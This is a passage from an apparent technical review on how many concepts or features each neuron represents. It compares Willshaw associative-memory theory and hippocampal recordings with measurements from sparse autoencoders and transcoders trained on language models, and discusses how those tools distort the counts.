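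Calculating mean usage would also require the total number of concepts. Gastaldi and colleagues suggest a rough upper limit of 30,000, the number of words an English speaker knows, though they doubt that the hippocampus stores words. With f = 0.0023, that limit would give a mean usage of 69 concepts per neuron, whereas the Willshaw formula predicts about 300 at capacity. Researchers cannot yet use recordings to choose between such figures, because each patient sees only a small sample of the concepts they know.

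#### When two memories merge

Gastaldi and colleagues also calculated how much overlap a memory network can tolerate, using units with graded firing rates and weights from the covariance rule. When the network recalls one concept, neurons that belong only to an associated concept receive input roughly in proportion to the fraction of neurons the two concepts share. If this input exceeds the firing threshold, those neurons become active too, and the network can no longer recall the first concept alone.

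With the model's main parameters, two memories merged when their overlap reached 22%. Parameters from macaque visual cortex raised this limit to 34%, and a version with inhibition and other parameters raised it to 50%. The limit hardly depended on the load or on whether two, three or four memories overlapped. The observed overlap of 4–5% is well below all these limits.

In the version with inhibition, the network could hold two concepts active together only if they shared at least about 5% of their neurons. The measured overlap of associated concepts is close to this minimum, but the relevant parameters for the human brain are unknown.

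These results apply when overlap is confined to small groups. If all pairs of patterns have the same positive correlation, the crosstalk variance contains a term proportional to M²/n, like the one Boboeva and colleagues found in Potts networks. Gastaldi and colleagues therefore propose M²/n as the relevant load instead of M/n.

Uniform overlap also implies that some neurons take part in far more concepts than others. If every pair of concepts shared 4% of their neurons at f = 0.0023, the standard deviation of the number of concepts per neuron would be about four times the mean. Kropff and Treves's popularity correction should therefore remove at least part of the extra crosstalk.

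### Learned image codes in a Willshaw network

Random patterns are convenient for theory, but a practical memory has to store codes derived from real data. Sacouto and Wichert trained an encoder to produce suitable codes from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two datasets of 70,000 small greyscale images each.

The encoder has k groups of units, each covering a randomly assigned patch of the image. The units in a group compete, and only the one that best matches the patch becomes active. Units that win too often receive a handicap, which evens out usage. Because each group has its own winner, two similar images can share many active units without having identical codes.

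Unit usage in the resulting codes was almost as even as in random codes of the same size. Sacouto and Wichert's plots show nearly the same activity levels for individual units in both kinds of code, but the paper does not quantify the difference. Usage was much less even in autoencoders, networks trained to compress and reconstruct images, although their training penalized departures from the desired activity level.

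To test pattern completion, Sacouto and Wichert deleted some active units from a stored code and measured the fraction of recalled units that were correct. With 1,024 units, this fraction was still high when the network held about eight times as many patterns as units. That load was close to the classical limit for complete cues, about 8,950 patterns, if the codes had the recommended eight active units. Codes from an older sparse-coding method used the units only slightly less evenly, but their accuracy fell rapidly as the memory filled.

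The comparison with random codes used hetero-association, where one image cues another. The learned codes came close to the random ones in the units recalled and in how often the output was nearest to the correct image. At very high loads, the learned codes activated more wrong units, which Sacouto and Wichert attribute to units still being used unevenly. On Fashion-MNIST, identification was even closer to that of random codes, perhaps because the images are more varied.

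This is good evidence that codes don't have to be independent to work well in a Willshaw network. Similar images share more units than the usage-preserving null model predicts, yet storage was nearly as efficient as for random codes. But the even usage came from the handicap for frequent winners, and the experiment does not show that ordinary training would produce it.

### Features per neuron in language models

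Ordinary training produces shared codes in small networks that compute logical formulas. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) classified each weight as positive, negative or zero, which turns the network into a table much like the one above. To detect that two inputs are both on, the network can connect both to the same set of neurons. Each neuron in the set adds up its inputs and becomes active only if the sum is high enough. The set acts as a codeword, and different codewords share neurons.

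Adler and colleagues found these structures in trained weights much more often than expected by chance. As the formulas became more complex, the networks eventually had no room for more codewords, and accuracy broke down. This resembles the capacity limit of an associative memory, although the networks were small and most had only one hidden layer.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) counted the transcoder features in language models that closely match single neurons. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that imitates an MLP layer using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Shabalin and Piotrowski matched each feature to the neuron with the most similar weights. They called the feature a neuron feature if the direction it detects and the direction it adds to the output both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 or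 0.7 with that neuron's corresponding directions.

In a transcoder with 262,000 features for the language model Gemma 3 4B, matched neurons had a median of 2 neuron features and a mean of 2.5. Usually there was one feature for each sign of the neuron's activation, with an occasional duplicate. If each sign counts as a separate unit, these neurons typically have about one neuron feature per unit.

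This count leaves out most of the reuse that the Willshaw theory describes. A direction can hardly be so similar to two perpendicular neurons at once, so the criterion largely restricts each feature to one neuron and excludes features spread over many. The MLP layer has 20,480 units when each sign counts separately. If every feature used 64 of them, the Willshaw formula would predict a mean usage of about 220 at capacity. The observed 2.5 does not contradict this prediction, because it does not count features spread over that many units.

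Other results from the same study suggest that neurons also take part in additional features:

- A neuron feature typically fired only about a third as often as the neuron it matched, so the neuron was also active in other contexts.
- A neuron's strongest activations usually concerned one thing and were about as easy to interpret as those of a transcoder feature. Its weaker activations often fell into several distinct groups.
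- When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in the layer were active, and none was specific to red. Some transcoder features combined two to four neurons into a clearer representation of the colour.
- Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features specific to 1,500 two-word phrases. The strongest activation of the selected transcoder feature fell on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for single neurons.

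The second result means measured usage depends on the activation threshold. Many neurons appear to have one meaning under top-k selection with k around 50, but they have several when the threshold is lower. Shabalin and Piotrowski are also unsure whether the language model itself represents all the features the transcoder finds, including the phrases.

*NeuronScope* (2026) similarly found several well-separated groups of meanings for a neuron in the fifth layer of Llama-3.1-8B. But such groups do not always correspond to separate concepts. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tested neurons with words that have more than one meaning. For neurons that a standard score flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of activating inputs shared a word form. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about money and about rivers may be detecting the word rather than representing two concepts.

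Reuse may also vary with depth. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) found more polysemantic channels in a later layer of an image network than in an earlier one. Language models may show the reverse. Shabalin and Piotrowski found few neuron features in early layers, but in late layers these features accounted for more than half of all feature activations. They suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic. A single figure for features per neuron for a whole network would hide such differences.

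### Which features occur together

Measuring co-activation requires a separate table, with one row for each input and one column for each feature. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) counts a feature as present if its activation exceeds a small threshold. The co-activation rate of feature j with feature i is the fraction of inputs where i is present in which j is also present.

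Here, too, an average can seem to support randomness when it follows from counting alone. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the language model Pythia-160M. Each had M = 16,384 features, of which s = 40 were active at a time. When they varied M and s, the mean frequency with which two features were active together closely followed

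s(s − 1)/(M(M − 1)),

once they had excluded features that were never active. With M = 16,384 and s = 40, this is about six in every million inputs. Independent features would give the same average. But if exactly s features are active in every input, each input contains s(s − 1) of the M(M − 1) ordered pairs, however strongly the features are correlated. Only the variation between pairs can reveal co-activation beyond chance.

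That variation partly reflects how common each feature is. A feature present in half of all inputs will have a co-activation rate of about 0.5 with every other feature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) corrects for this with an Ising model, which has one parameter for each feature to account for how often it occurs. It also has one for each pair, which measures the direct association that remains after allowing for all the other features. This model does much the same job for co-activation as the usage-preserving null model does for overlaps.

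Costa and Tolooshams multiplied the overlap of two codewords by the average product of their features' activations. During training, the squared overlaps across all pairs increased, but the squared values of this measure peaked early and then fell. Overlap had therefore shifted towards pairs that were rarely or only weakly active together.

When the autoencoder had to detect and reconstruct features with the same normalised weights and no bias, features that were often strongly active together had nearly perpendicular codewords, but many such pairs had positive overlaps when it could use separate weights. An association between co-activation and codeword overlap may therefore come from the autoencoder rather than from the language model.

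### How sparse autoencoders distort the count

A sparse autoencoder can also change which features appear in the table. These effects are largest when features are correlated, which is when departures from the random model matter most.

One such effect is feature hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, demonstrated it with two features that had perpendicular codewords and an autoencoder that could learn only one direction. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder learned the more common one correctly. When the second feature occurred only with the first, in 20% of the inputs that contained the first, the learned direction included the second feature at about a quarter of the weight of the first. This mixture reduces the average reconstruction error, although it represents neither feature correctly. Negatively correlated features produced a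 mixture with a negative weight.

Hedging can create overlaps that do not exist in the network. If the autoencoder mixes a quarter of the same missing feature into two directions that should be perpendicular, their overlap becomes 1/17, or about 0.06. With 1,000 units, this is almost twice the standard deviation of random overlaps. A low enough threshold for "takes part" also adds the missing feature's units to both codewords.

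Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in autoencoders with 128 to 65,536 features, trained on Gemma-2-2b. Hedging was most severe in autoencoders with 4,096 features or fewer, but all of them showed some.

Wider autoencoders are more prone to feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, a feature for cities in the United States might fail to activate for New York because a New York feature already represents being a city in the United States. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that this can make the code sparser without reducing accuracy, so training that rewards sparsity encourages it.

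Absorption can make a random code look structured. Suppose "US city" and ten individual cities have codewords on separate units. If each city feature absorbs the general one at equal strength, every city's codeword also includes the "US city" units. The number of features using each of those units rises from 1 to 11, the overlap between any two cities rises from 0 to 0.5, and the overlap between each city and the general feature rises to 0.71. The measured co-activation of "New York" and "US city" falls to zero, although "US city" is present whenever "New York" is. The table then shows heavily used units and a group of overlapping codewords that the original code did not have.

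Narrowing an autoencoder worsens hedging and widening it worsens absorption, so changing the width cannot solve both problems. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes two other distortions. In feature splitting, the autoencoder learns several narrow features, such as separate ones for commas and question marks, without a general feature for punctuation. In composition, it learns "red triangle" instead of "red" and "triangle". Splitting increases with width, so both M and the mean usage Mk/n depend on the autoencoder.

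The chosen sparsity also matters. In small models with known features, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that autoencoders mixed correlated features into one another's directions but kept uncorrelated ones separate. Autoencoders may also hide real overlap. According to *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), standard autoencoders tend to learn perpendicular directions, whether or not the features occur together.

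Keeping only features that recur across training runs with different random seeds removes many doubtful ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared nine autoencoders with 32,768 features each, all trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M. About 35% of the features in one autoencoder had no match in any of the other eight.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that this requirement greatly changes how M grows with width. When they widened a transcoder from about 32,000 features to a million, the number that recurred with a second seed rose only from 9,800 to 22,000. In one type of transcoder, many features that did not match a neuron had barely moved from their random starting directions. When training started from neuron directions instead, the share of features whose detecting direction resembled a neuron rose from 11% to 92%. Recurrence is a useful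 check, but the count can still depend on where training starts, and the requirement may exclude real features that the method does not find in every run.

### Random networks as a control

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) fitted sparse autoencoders to a trained language model and to versions of it with random weights. Automated interpretability scores, which test whether a verbal description matches a feature's activations, were similar for both. The scores fell almost to chance when random vectors replaced the representations of the input words. Regularities in the text can therefore produce features that seem meaningful even when the language model is untrained.

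*SAEBench* (2025) found clearer differences with other tests. Autoencoders trained on Pythia-1B did better on most measures than those trained on a version with random weights, particularly at isolating known concepts in a few features. But the random network still preserved much of the information in the text. Linear readouts of its activations identified these concepts with 84% accuracy, compared with 94% for the trained network. The random network also scored higher on one measure of how selectively features affect concepts.

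*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fixed some of the weights in sparse autoencoders at or near random values and found that they still performed competitively. Fully trained autoencoders explained significantly more of the variation in the activations in all 30 comparisons, but were significantly better at identifying concepts from a single feature in only 21. A count of features per neuron is therefore evidence about learning only if it exceeds the count from a random network, and it should not depend on directions that were set at random in the autoencoder.

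None of the language-model results above tests the Willshaw prediction directly. A test would have to measure f and M for features that recur across seeds, using neurons after the nonlinearity, and compare both unit usage and overlaps with the two null models. It would also have to vary the number of features until readout failed, because a network that is not full can have any mean usage below the predicted maximum. Adler and colleagues could do this in small networks because they controlled the logical formulas, but the number of features in a language model is unknown.
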